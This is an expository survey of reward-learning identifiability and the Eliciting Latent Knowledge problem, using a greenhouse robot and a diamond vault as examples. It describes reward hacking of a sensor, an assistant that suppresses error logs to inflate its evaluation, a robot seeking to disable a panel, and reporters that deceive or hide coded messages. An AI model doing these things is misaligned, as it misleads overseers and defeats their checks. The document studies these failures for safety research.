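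Any reward function R can be part of such a split, because there is a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Additional environments don't help, because an unrestricted planner can map any reward to whatever the agent does in each of them. Armstrong and Mindermann do not find this surprising. Their main result is that the usual remedy for such theorems, preferring simple explanations, fails.

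They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Suppose that a grower waters whenever the soil is dry. Three degenerate explanations fit this policy:

- The grower has no preferences, and the planner produces watering whatever the reward is.
- The reward is 1 for each action the grower takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
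- The reward is −1 for each action the grower takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any program that specifies a planner and a reward that together produce the policy can be extended to specify a degenerate pair. The extra code applies the planner to the reward, which gives the policy, and then builds the degenerate pair from the policy. This takes only a few lines, even when added to the shortest such program, so no explanation can be much simpler than the degenerate ones. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language in which the extra steps are short, since one could design a language that gives a favoured explanation the shortest code.

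A similar argument shows that we cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite by preferring the simpler explanation. If a planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of its reward before applying p. For example, a grower who wants healthy plants and waters them sensibly behaves like one who wants dead plants and reliably chooses the worst way to kill them. The second explanation needs only two extra minus signs, so it is almost as simple as the first.

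Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, citing human biases as evidence. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect appeared stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a person's planner would have to specify the strength of each such bias. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds about it, so the policy alone may not contain the information needed to choose an account.

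The observer therefore has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* about which rewards are plausible and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They point out that people routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and that these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they did not derive from observed behaviour alone.

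Even when the two goals would lead to different actions, inferring the robot's goal from its behavior requires assumptions about its planner. A robot that reaches for the cloth may have a goal about the outcome but a planner that confuses the sensor with the soil.

Later research studies a less extreme case than knowing nothing about the planner, in which the observer's model of the agent is somewhat wrong. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that the standard formulation infers a reward from a policy that the agent computed from that reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* determines exactly how far an agent can depart from each standard model of that computation before the observer draws faulty conclusions about the reward. Even when the observer's conclusions are robust to such departures, they don't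 resolve any ambiguity about the reward that would remain if the model were correct.

### Where the outcome and signal goals fit

The costs cancel, so the difference between the greenhouse's two goals is Rₛ − Rₒ = M(s′) − W(s′). It is 0 on every transition in the training support and 1 on every transition into the cloth state. The signal goal therefore changes the outcome goal's rewards only on transitions that training never reaches, which Skalse and colleagues call a mask of those transitions.

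Potential shaping cannot produce this difference. It would have to add 1 to the reward for idling in the cloth state, so 0.9Φ − Φ = 1 and the potential of that state would be −10. If the dry state has a potential of 0, the reward for moving from there to the cloth state would then change by 0.9 × (−10) = −9 instead of +1. Changing the potential of the dry state could fix this transition but would also change the reward for idling there, which has to stay the same. Shaping preserves the optimal policy in every environment, but a mask may change it once the masked transitions become reachable.

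Three of the four data sources in the table leave the rewards of the masked transitions undetermined. Combining these three doesn't help, because each fits both goals equally well. This changes if the transitions are rare but reachable. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes every available action with some positive probability, so once the panel is off, unlimited data from that agent would include transitions involving the cloth.

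The fourth source, comparisons of trajectory fragments, can distinguish the two goals, but only with fragments that training does not produce. These comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition, including unreachable ones such as idling in the cloth state. With β = 1, a grower would prefer this transition to an empty fragment with probability 0.5 under the outcome goal and 0.73 under the signal goal. However, the theorem assumes that somebody shows the fragment to an evaluator who can see the full state. No run of the training greenhouse contains this fragment, so the grower would have to put the cloth on the sensor by hand or simulate a day when somebody had.

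## Whether the ambiguity between outcome and signal is harmless

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a test for whether ambiguity in a reward function is harmless, and they credit the test to earlier work. The feedback is consistent with a set of candidate rewards, called the *feasible set*. The ambiguity is harmless if all the candidates are equivalent for the intended use.

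Suppose the intended use is to choose a policy. Let J(π, R) be the expected return of policy π under reward R, and J*(R) the highest return any policy achieves under R. If R is the reward the designers want, using π loses J*(R) − J(π, R). The candidates are equivalent if this loss is zero for every candidate R and every policy π that is optimal under some other candidate.

Positive scaling and potential shaping pass this test in any environment, because neither changes which policy is best. Redistributing reward between the possible results of an action passes only while the probabilities of those results stay the same. In the earlier example, the redistributed reward was 1 for a blocked hose, so if the hose became permanently blocked, a robot with that reward would keep trying to water every day.

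Scaling a learned reward is harmless when that reward alone is used to choose a policy, but it can change the robot's behavior when the reward is combined with another. Suppose the grower adds a separate penalty of 2 for each watering, to cover a higher water bill. With the original reward, watering is then worth 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the robot stops watering. With the reward scaled by ten, watering is worth 8 − 2 = 6, so the robot keeps watering.

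### The greenhouse after training

The outcome goal and the signal goal both pass the test while the panel is on, because both make the robot water the plants. Once the robot can wet the sensor, a robot with the signal goal will use the cloth, which scores 0.9 under that goal, instead of watering, which scores 0.8. The grower's daily score, which follows the outcome goal, then falls from 0.8 to −0.1.

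| Conditions of use | Best action under the signal goal | Its value under the outcome goal | Loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel on | water the plants | 0.8 | 0 |
| Panel off | wet only the sensor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Panel off, but the cloth carries a penalty of 0.3 | water the plants | 0.8 | 0 |
| A leak has already wet the sensor | do nothing | 0 | 0.8 |
| The sensor has jammed on "dry" | do nothing | 0 | 0.8 |

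The loss is guaranteed to be zero for use inside the training support. Use outside it may also be harmless, as the third row shows, but that depends on the cost of the cloth, which the training data contain no information about.

Lazzati and Metelli see two drawbacks in the test. It is hard to carry out except for simple kinds of feedback and simple uses, and it gives only a pass or a fail. A greenhouse in which the signal goal lost 0.001 a day would fail just as the one in the table does.

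### An evaluator who sees only part of the state

If the grower looks only at the sensor, taking the panel off during training does not remove the ambiguity, because cloth days then occur but the grower cannot tell them from watered days. Lang and colleagues worked out exactly what ambiguity remains after such an evaluator's comparisons.

A matrix B describes the evaluator's beliefs. Each row stands for a possible observation, each column for a possible event, and each entry is the probability that the evaluator assigns to that event after that observation. Suppose that after seeing a wet reading, the grower assigns probability 0.9 to the robot having watered the plants and 0.1 to the cloth having caused the reading.

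| The grower sees | Robot watered | Robot used the cloth | Robot did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet reading | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dry reading | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The grower compares days by their expected returns, which are the entries of the product BG, where G lists the returns of the three kinds of day. Under the outcome goal, G = (0.8, −0.1, 0), so the expected return is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.71 for a wet reading and 0 for a dry one. Under the usual noise model, unlimited comparisons determine nothing about G except the difference between these two numbers.

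Two return functions therefore lead to the same labels exactly when B turns their difference into a constant. The constant has no effect on choices, and the rest of the difference must lie in the *kernel* of B, the set of vectors that B turns into zero. Here the kernel contains the vectors (x, y, 0) with 0.9x + 0.1y = 0, which are the multiples of (1, −9, 0). Raising the return of a watered day by any amount and lowering that of a cloth day by nine times as much therefore leaves every label unchanged.

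Subtracting a tenth of (1, −9, 0) from the outcome goal's returns gives (0.7, 0.8, 0). A wet reading is still worth 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.71, but the cloth now has a higher return than watering. These are the returns of a goal that values a wet reading at 0.9 and ignores the plants. The original signal goal, which values the reading at 1, doesn't fit the labels because it would make a wet reading worth 0.81. The signal goal that fits values the reading at exactly the grower's confidence in it. If the grower never suspected the cloth, the first row would be (1, 0, 0), the kernel would contain every multiple of (0, 1, 0), and the original signal goal would fit too.

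In longer tasks, a second restriction narrows the ambiguity: a return has to come from rewards for individual states, so not every list of numbers can be a return function. Lang and colleagues prove that the undetectable differences in return are the members of the kernel that some reward function could produce, again up to a constant. The undetectable differences in reward also include potential shaping. Unlike shaping, a difference in the kernel can change the optimal policy.

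In their examples, an assistant installs software and an evaluator reads the log. In one, the assistant has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for programming graphics chips. The attempt succeeds half the time. The total return is 11 for a success, −4 for a logged failure and 1 for not trying. The assistant can also suppress error messages, which keeps a failure out of the log but lowers its return to −5. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

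The honest attempt is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 on average, and the attempt with suppressed errors is worth 3. But a hidden failure looks to the evaluator like an even chance of −5 or 1, which averages −2, so suppressing errors appears to be worth 4.5. Standard training on this evaluator's comparisons therefore produces an assistant that hides its errors. This would change only if the evaluator, on seeing a log that shows no errors, thought the probability of a hidden failure was above 5/6.

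Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy raises its apparent return while increasing the evaluator's average overestimate. In the opposite failure, *overjustification*, a policy gives up real return to keep the evaluator from underestimating it, for instance by filling the log with details that nobody wants. They prove that when observations have no noise, any suboptimal policy that standard training prefers to the truly optimal ones must show at least one of these failures.

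That training method assumes the evaluator sees everything. In the CUDA example, the assistant still hid its errors even when the learner was given the correct matrix B. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without error suppression, so the labels determine only an average of the two returns, and the return for success with suppression could be arbitrarily high. The informed learner found the optimal policy in the three other settings tested, but in one of these the theory also left an ambiguity, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. The environments were tiny, and the researchers wrote the simulated evaluator's beliefs themselves.

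### When partial observation is enough

A different software example shows how the labels can determine the returns even though two runs look identical. The assistant first installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation with default settings leaves no message, so the log looks as if the assistant had stopped after Python. But three other runs have distinctive logs. Let s, i, f and e be the rewards for the starting state, for having installed Python, for a failed NumPy installation and for having stopped. Without discounting, the returns of the three runs are

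- s + 3e, if the assistant stops at once,
- s + f + 2e, if it tries NumPy without Python and fails,
- s + i + f + e, if it installs Python and then fails with NumPy.

The first return minus the second plus the third is s + i + 2e, which is the return of installing Python and stopping. Comparisons of the recognisable runs therefore determine the return of one of the two runs that look alike. The labels also give the average of the two returns, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs, which determines the other return as long as the evaluator considers both runs possible. A grower could use the same arithmetic to find the return of a cloth day from longer runs in which the cloth visibly falls off the sensor, provided everything else in those runs has a known reward.

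Noisy observations can still separate the two goals. If the grower gets a blurred photograph instead of a sensor reading, it might show the right scene with probability 0.8 and otherwise make a watered day look like a cloth day or the reverse. If the grower considers both kinds of day equally likely beforehand, a photograph that seems to show a watered day is worth 0.62 under the outcome goal, and one that seems to show the cloth is worth 0.08. Under the signal goal, the values are 0.82 and 0.88. The preference between the photographs reverses, so enough labels will separate the goals, and a blurred picture of the whole greenhouse therefore carries more information about them than a sharp picture of the sensor alone.

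Lang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for evaluators who apply Bayes' rule and give every possible run some probability beforehand. The result requires as many possible observations as runs, and the noise must be invertible in the sense of linear algebra. Even if each run produces its own pattern of observations, some differences in return stay hidden when one run's pattern is an even mixture of two others'.

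This assumes the learner knows B. If no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead only to small errors in the inferred returns. But evaluators differ from one another, and nobody holds beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what evaluators expect about a few features that affect the reward.

### Choosing for the worst candidate

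When the feedback leaves several candidate rewards, most reward-learning methods return one of them and optimise it as if it were the true reward. For the greenhouse without its panel, this could mean a loss of 0 or of 0.9 a day, and the method does not show which. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the policy that minimises the largest loss across all the candidates. They call the remaining loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the intended use. This number replaces the harmlessness test's yes-or-no answer.

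This comparison assumes that the outcome goal and the signal goal are the only candidates. A robot that always waters loses nothing under the outcome goal and 0.1 under the signal goal, while one that always uses the cloth loses 0.9 under the outcome goal and nothing under the signal goal. A robot that uses the cloth on a fraction x of days loses 0.9x under the outcome goal and 0.1(1 − x) under the signal goal. The larger of these two losses is smallest at x = 0.1, where both are 0.09. With the panel on, the larger loss can be reduced to zero.

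So the robust robot still wets only the sensor on one day in ten. The method treats both candidates as goals the grower might have, so it protects against the possibility that the grower wants a wet reading. Adding blends of the two goals to the set does not change this choice, but adding more extreme goals does. If the set also contains a goal that assigns 2 to the reading and −1 to the water, always watering can lose 1.1, and the robust choice is to use the cloth on 55 per cent of days. Such goals also fit the training data, so the grower's protection depends on which goals somebody chose to include in the set. Lazzati and Metelli restrict every reward to values between 0 and 1, which keeps the losses finite but is itself an assumption about what people might want.

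Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, has a narrower use, estimating how much better one policy is than another. Watering scores 0.9 more than using the cloth under the outcome goal and 0.1 less under the signal goal. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.4, the midpoint of 0.9 and −0.1, and it can be wrong by 0.5 in either direction. Because the two goals rank the policies differently, the data don't settle which is better. Watering beats idling by 0.8 under both goals, so that difference can be estimated without error.

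The approach requires the feasible set to contain the target reward, so the model of how evaluators give feedback must be correct. Designers must also specify how the reward will be used. To plan for the greenhouse without its panel, for example, they must know that the panel will come off and what the robot will then be able to do. If the worst-case loss is too high, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more feedback or, if none is available, accepting a weaker guarantee.

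### Predicting choices in new conditions

Bellot and colleagues derive bounds for an observer who has no say in how a system was trained and only wants to predict what it will do. In their medical example, a second drug will fix the blood-pressure variable Z at 1. Forty per cent of patients already have Z = 1, and among them treatment 1 always succeeds and treatment 0 succeeds half the time. The other 60 per cent might all do well or all do badly once the drug changes Z. So as far as the observer can tell, the average score the system predicts could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1, and from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0.

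The advantage of treatment 1 in the system's own model thus lies between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. This range includes both negative and positive values, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 if more than two thirds of patients had Z = 1 in training. The bounds tighten as the new conditions become more familiar, and when the observer has seen the system perform in several environments.

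These bounds assume that the system had correct beliefs in training about the effects of its actions, that it chooses whatever maximises its expected utility, that the training data satisfy positivity, and that the observer knows what the new conditions will change. If the system learns only that some variable will behave differently, and not how, the observer cannot rule anything out. Some of the assumptions can be relaxed, but this loosens the bounds. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the system's beliefs to differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1, measured by total variation distance, the lower limit for treatment 1 fell from −0.4 to −0.55.

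The most important assumption here is that the observer records the same utility that the system maximises. This assumption fails if the observer records whether the plants have water while the robot pursues the reading. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical system that pursues its own notion of health instead of the recorded marker. If nothing is assumed about how the two are related, the advantage of either treatment could be as low as −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer can learn nothing from observed behaviour about the system's choices in new conditions.

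They then assume that whenever the marker indicates health, the system's own notion of health agrees with probability at least α. The lower limit on a treatment's advantage becomes αP − 1, where P is the share of patients who have Z = 1 and do well under that treatment. With α = 0.9, this gives −0.64 for treatment 1 and −0.82 for treatment 0. Both are better than −1, but α and P cannot exceed 1, so the limit can never rise above zero and rule out a treatment. To rule one out, the observer would also need to assume that the system seldom counts an unhealthy patient as healthy. In the greenhouse, this would mean assuming that the robot places little value on a wet reading over dry soil, which is the point in doubt.

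### How much the unvisited cases matter

These results are compatible with the view that the ambiguity is harmless while the measurement is reliable. If the evaluator sees the full state, unlimited comparisons determine the best policy in the environment where the runs took place, so any remaining ambiguity cannot matter there. Lang and colleagues add that even an evaluator who sees nothing would give correct verdicts on average if that evaluator knew exactly which policy the system followed and reasoned perfectly about its effects, though they call this case unrealistic. Many machines also operate only in conditions that their owners control, and a grower who can keep the panel shut doesn't need to know what the robot would do if it were open.

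Rare lapses need not change this conclusion. If the panel falls off on one day in a thousand, and the grower puts it back the same evening, a robot with the signal goal loses an average of 0.0009 a day, about 0.1% of its usual score. The grower might reasonably buy better hoses before paying to find out the robot's goal.

The opposing view is that the ambiguity defeats the purpose of learning a reward. Lazzati and Metelli consider the main strength of learning a reward to be that it can carry an agent's preferences over to new settings. Someone who wants only the old behaviour in the old environment could copy the behaviour. On this view, a reward function that is reliable only in situations covered by the training data fails at the one task it was needed for. Bellot and colleagues likewise want predictions for new situations in which thorough safety testing is impractical.

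The figure of one day in a thousand also assumes that the panel comes off by accident. A robot with the signal goal gains 0.1 for each day that it can use the cloth instead of watering. With thirty days left, it would therefore put up to 3 units of effort into opening the panel for good, fifteen times the effort of watering once, while a robot with the outcome goal would put in none. If opening the panel takes no more effort than that, a robot with the signal goal will make the separating cases common, and the rate of accidents in training will not predict how often they occur. The case for ignoring the ambiguity is therefore strongest where the robot cannot affect the panel or the sensor, and it weakens as the robot gains more ways to act on its surroundings.

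## Reporting the truth or predicting the evaluator

A grower who cannot keep the robot away from the sensor could ask it whether the plants really have water. But somebody has to train the robot to answer, and the grower can only check its answers against their own beliefs. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine whether such training produces true answers or only answers that people would accept. *Latent knowledge* is information that a trained model uses internally but does not output, and researchers call the problem of getting the model to report it ELK.

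### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

In their example, an automated vault protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot work out how to use the vault's many devices against a skilled thief. A learned model, the *predictor*, takes the first part of the camera's video and a possible sequence of vault actions, and predicts the rest of the video. A search procedure tries many sequences, and the vault carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

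A video can look good because the vault stopped the thief, or because the actions put a fake diamond on the pedestal or a false picture in front of the camera. People who cannot follow the actions will rate these videos equally. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a more capable system may find plans that deceive every camera. The owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect against their own security system.

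The predictor cannot predict what a hacked camera will show without taking the hacking into account, so its internal calculations should contain the missing information. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, another part of the network that reads these calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases where they are confident of the answer because a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough to notice.

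Christiano and colleagues hope that the reporter will still answer truthfully in cases that people cannot judge. They find this plausible because the predictor has already inferred what is happening and the reporter only has to put it into words. They look for clear failures rather than formally defining what a model knows. In a clear failure, the question concerns a concrete fact, the reporter's answer is plainly wrong, and the predictor correctly predicts the visible effects of the event that the reporter denies.

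### Why two different reporters have the same loss

To make the problem definite, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables joined by arrows in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. One variable in the people's network might be the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space.

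The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the people's variables. It looks for the diamond among the points, checks which human location it is in, and answers accordingly. The *human simulator* uses the predictor only to get the predicted video, then works out what a person would conclude from that video and the actions.

Let v be everything that the person labelling a case can see, h(v) the person's answer, and z the predictor's internal state. The two reporters get the same loss for the following reasons:

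1. The label is h(v), because a person supplies it.
2. The human simulator computes h(v), so its answer matches the label.
3. The direct translator computes an answer t(z) from the predictor's state. This answer is true if the predictor represents the case correctly.
4. People label only cases that they understand, so h(v) is also true, and t(z) = h(v).

Any loss that compares answers with labels is therefore the same for both reporters if the predictor is accurate and the labels contain no mistakes. The table shows how each reporter answers when asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

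| Case | Truth | Label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | no | no | no | no |
| The thief holds up an obviously fake picture of the diamond | no | no | no | no |
| The thief deceives the camera without a trace | no | none | no | yes |

The fake picture in the third row rules out a reporter that answers "yes" whenever a diamond appears on the screen, but not one that predicts what a person would conclude. Similarly, the soil check in the greenhouse could not rule out a goal about the grower's grade.

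The last row distinguishes the human simulator from a reporter that tells the truth. A person watching the video would make the same mistake as the simulator, so nobody would notice it. If the owner uses the simulator to screen the vault's plans, any plan that would deceive a person will pass.

Mistakes in the labels, like the grower's wrong grades, break the tie in the wrong direction. Suppose each reporter gives probability 0.99 to the answer it favours, and a person wrongly labels a hidden theft "yes". That label multiplies the odds of the human simulator over the direct translator by 0.99/0.01 = 99. Two such labels multiply them by 99² = 9,801.

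Christiano and colleagues nevertheless focus on perfect labels, because the equal loss is a problem even then. They also reason that a training method that favoured the translator under perfect labels would still favour it if some labels were wrong. To reduce mistakes, they suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and having an AI critic point out how that person might be wrong.

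### How the reporters correspond to the two goals

| Goal | Corresponding reporter | What the reporter's answer depends on | Answer when tampering deceives the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome goal | Direct translator | what the predictor represents about the diamond | "No, it is gone" |
| Signal goal | Human simulator | what a person would conclude from the video and the actions | "Yes, it is there" |

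The human simulator resembles a signal goal because it gives the same answer in any two situations that look the same to the person. The resemblance is weaker in other respects.

A reporter answers questions and need not want anything. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* calls it a common confusion to think that the human simulator wants to look good to people. It says the simulator reasons about each question by itself, much as a person would, instead of looking up the answer in the predictor. Even a reporter that sincerely tried to answer correctly would fail on hard questions if it had learned to reason only from questions that people can answer. The trainers therefore need a reporter with a particular structure, and an honest objective would not be enough.

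The direct translator also depends on the predictor's model of the world, which can be wrong. If a thief hides the theft from both the people and the predictor, the translator wrongly reports that the diamond is still there, whereas a goal about outcomes is satisfied only if the diamond is there.

A translation also requires the two sets of concepts to match. Christiano and colleagues admit they cannot say precisely what the translation should do, or why one should exist. Their intuition is that both networks predict well because they correspond to reality, so a translation could map the predictor's variables to reality and then to the human variables. Hibbard's model-based agents faced a similar difficulty.

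Christiano and colleagues give the example of people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and a predictor that represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the reporter may answer that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people associate with the word. That answer would be wrong if someone had poisoned the guests. They set such borderline cases aside because existing methods already fail on clear-cut questions about diamonds.

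Many reporters besides the human simulator and the direct translator fit the labels, so ruling out the human simulator does not leave the direct translator as the only candidate. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that a reporter could reason in concepts quite unlike human ones and still answer every question that people can answer. *ELK Proposal* gives a more specific case, credited to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. In that proposal, the predictor has to do part of its thinking through a simulated human mind, which should encourage it to explain the situation to that mind truthfully. But it could instead send the simulated person video from imaginary extra cameras, showing exactly what they would record. This works throughout training and fails when the tampering would have deceived the imaginary cameras as well.

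### Better-informed evaluators

Christiano and colleagues test training methods through a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a situation where it produces a bad reporter. One coherent counterexample is enough to reject a method, even if the situation is unlikely, because they want a method that works however training shapes the predictor. Their counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often it would.

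One proposal is to let a person operate the vault, try to deceive an observer, and then label the case. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator considers three of them and exploits one, while the observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer then gives an answer that doesn't match the label, so the direct translator has the lower loss.

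The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a person who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter detects the operator's tampering whenever the predictor does, and when the predictor misses the tampering, the direct translator misses it too. The labels again give the translator no advantage. But the reporter would miss an attack that uses physics no person understands, such as an obscure effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

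AI assistants could extend people's understanding by helping them form hypotheses and run experiments. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest, and find that the remaining difficulty is efficiency. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, may acquire some knowledge much more efficiently than people can acquire it in a form they understand. For instance, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can explain why they fold that way.

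A useful method should need only a little more computation than training the predictor alone. Within that budget, the predictor may represent facts that even the assisted evaluators do not know. If so, a reporter that simulates those evaluators fits every label and still misses some tampering.

A more speculative method, *imitative generalisation*, searches for the change to the people's network that would most improve their predictions. If they adopted that change, they might know as much about the vault as the predictor does. But the best network for predicting video may have no variables for "diamond" or "robber". People could then use it to predict the video without being able to tell where the diamond is. They would still have to match its variables with their own concepts, a task that Christiano and colleagues call *ontology identification*.

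### Penalties on the reporter's structure

If two reporters fit the labels equally well, a penalty on some feature of a reporter's internal workings might determine which one training produces. Training would minimise the sum of the loss and the penalty, so it would favour the reporter with the smaller penalty.

A penalty on complexity might favour the direct translator, because it needs only a kind of dictionary between two sets of concepts, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. However, the dictionary can grow with the predictor's network, while the simulator's size depends only on the network that represents people's reasoning.

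Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, while people recognise moving objects made up of many cells. The translator must store the exact cell pattern of each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only how the objects behave, and that description grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is the simpler reporter.

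A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The simulator must infer a whole situation from the video to answer even one question, whereas the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. But looking up an answer may also be slow if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, because the answer may depend on very many of them.

The time penalty then works only if the training cases contain problems that are hard for the simulator but easy for the translator. Hard problems alone are not enough, because some, such as decrypting a message, might be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some data set gives the translator a large enough advantage, and they left this question for further research.

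Another way to separate the reporters is to use the order of the predictor's calculations. The predictor calculates the diamond's location before the video, which is furthest *downstream*. A penalty on using downstream variables should favour the translator, which can answer once the predictor has calculated that the robber takes the diamond. The simulator needs the whole predicted video, because the robber's fake screen might rip and reveal the theft.

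The breaker's counterexample is a robber who first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. The predictor can then establish that people will believe the diamond is safe before it has computed whether the robber will steal it. Suppose a reporter answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It finishes sooner than the translator, but it is wrong if the robber takes the diamond.

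Another option is to penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. The simulator works with almost any predictor because it needs only a predicted video, while the translator's dictionary works with only one. But a bad reporter could check whether it is attached to the expected predictor and give nonsensical answers if it is not. It would then avoid the penalty because it would work with only one predictor.

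*Consistency checks* look for suspicious patterns across many cases. Suppose that an action X looks innocent but is a step towards corrupting the camera. After X, the predictor assigns a probability of 49 per cent to tampering and 1 per cent to a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond appears safe about half the time. People who do not understand X assign 1 per cent to each, so when the diamond appears safe, they consider the two explanations equally likely.

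The human simulator thus reports tampering in about 25 per cent of cases with X and a safe diamond in another 25 per cent, but hardly ever both. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide in about 6 per cent of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49 per cent and a safe diamond in 1 per cent, with no negative correlation if the two events are independent. Penalising the negative correlation would therefore favour the translator.

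A bad reporter could start from the simulator's answers and adjust them until the correlation disappears. This would take information about where people's predictions go wrong, which seems to require running the huge predictor many times. But a smaller model might reveal the same errors. If the people's network has size N, the smaller model 2N and the predictor 10¹²N, and the compute for each run is proportional to size, then a thousand runs of the smaller model take 2,000N units of compute, far less than the 10¹²N for a single run of the predictor.

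Christiano and colleagues consider this argument far from conclusive and think some consistency check may still give the translator a large advantage. Christiano estimated about a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

### The 2022 prize

*ELK prize results* describes a competition held in January and February 2022 by the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that had published the original report. The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal won a prize if the judges thought it overcame every counterexample listed so far. The judges then found new counterexamples to the winning ideas.

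Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters that are sensitive to what happens in the world even when the video stays the same. For example, the video can be identical whether the diamond is safe or a thief has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while the direct translator gives different answers. Training could therefore reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

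However, a reporter can vary its answers without tracking the diamond. It can work out which situations a person would consider possible, then use the predictor's internal state as a random number to choose among them. In the labelled cases, people are almost certain what happened, so nearly every choice gives the right answer. In unclear cases, the answers vary in ways unrelated to the diamond.

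Random answers may even earn more of the reward than true ones. Suppose the diamond is gone in 1 per cent of the cases with a particular video, but a person would estimate 10 per cent. The translator's answers differ in 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2 per cent, of randomly chosen pairs of these cases. The randomising reporter's answers differ in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. Trainers could avoid this by rewarding different answers only when the diamond's location differs, but they would then need correct labels for hidden tampering.

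The best of these proposals received only honourable mentions. The Alignment Research Center had already noted that human simulation might be much simpler and faster than translation, and a simulator that randomises its answers would keep that advantage.

A more popular idea was to reward answers useful to a second AI, for example in guessing the predictor's internal state. Random choices would be harder for the second AI to use. But the reporter could hide a code in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions people have no firm opinion about. Entrants tried to prevent this by restricting the form of the answers and checking them for consistency. But the video doesn't settle some facts, including whether tampering occurred, and a reporter could still use its answers about them to carry the code.

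Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal based on continuity. A thief might raise a false screen in front of the camera, faster at each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The human simulator answers that the diamond is gone on the first nine attempts and safe on the tenth, although the world has barely changed between the ninth and the tenth. The direct translator gives the same answer on all ten.

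Training could penalise such jumps between cases where the predictor's internal states are similar. But similar internal states may not represent similar situations. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" changes the state slightly but greatly changes what it represents. The translator would then jump more than the simulator.

Other winners proposed training a series of reporters alongside gradually more capable predictors. Translation may be the simplest method for the first predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small update. This fails if a predictor acquires a completely new way of modelling the world. The reporter must then learn a new translation all at once, and adding a human simulator for the new part may be simpler.

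A related suggestion was to train the reporter on the judgements of increasingly careful evaluators and hope that it extrapolates to reporting the truth. The reporter might instead learn to imitate an evaluator slightly more careful than any in the training data, and a good enough deception would still mislead that evaluator.

Most of these objections depend on human simulation being simpler or faster than direct translation. The judges allowed that assumption because they wanted a method that works in the worst case, but it may be false for the networks people actually train. If translation is usually easier, ordinary training on simple questions might be enough, and researchers have since built data sets to test this in language models. For the worst case, *ELK Proposal* gives a 90 per cent probability that no simple design escapes every counterexample. Friedl and colleagues later proved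 an impossibility result for training on feedback alone.

### From penalties to explanations

The Alignment Research Center then changed its approach. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from late 2022, keeps the vault example but focuses on why the predictor's output shows a diamond on camera. In trusted cases, the usual explanation is that the diamond stays where it is. If a new output also shows a diamond but that explanation does not account for it, the system raises an alarm. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the aim as flagging unusual behaviour without having to understand all of a model's reasoning.

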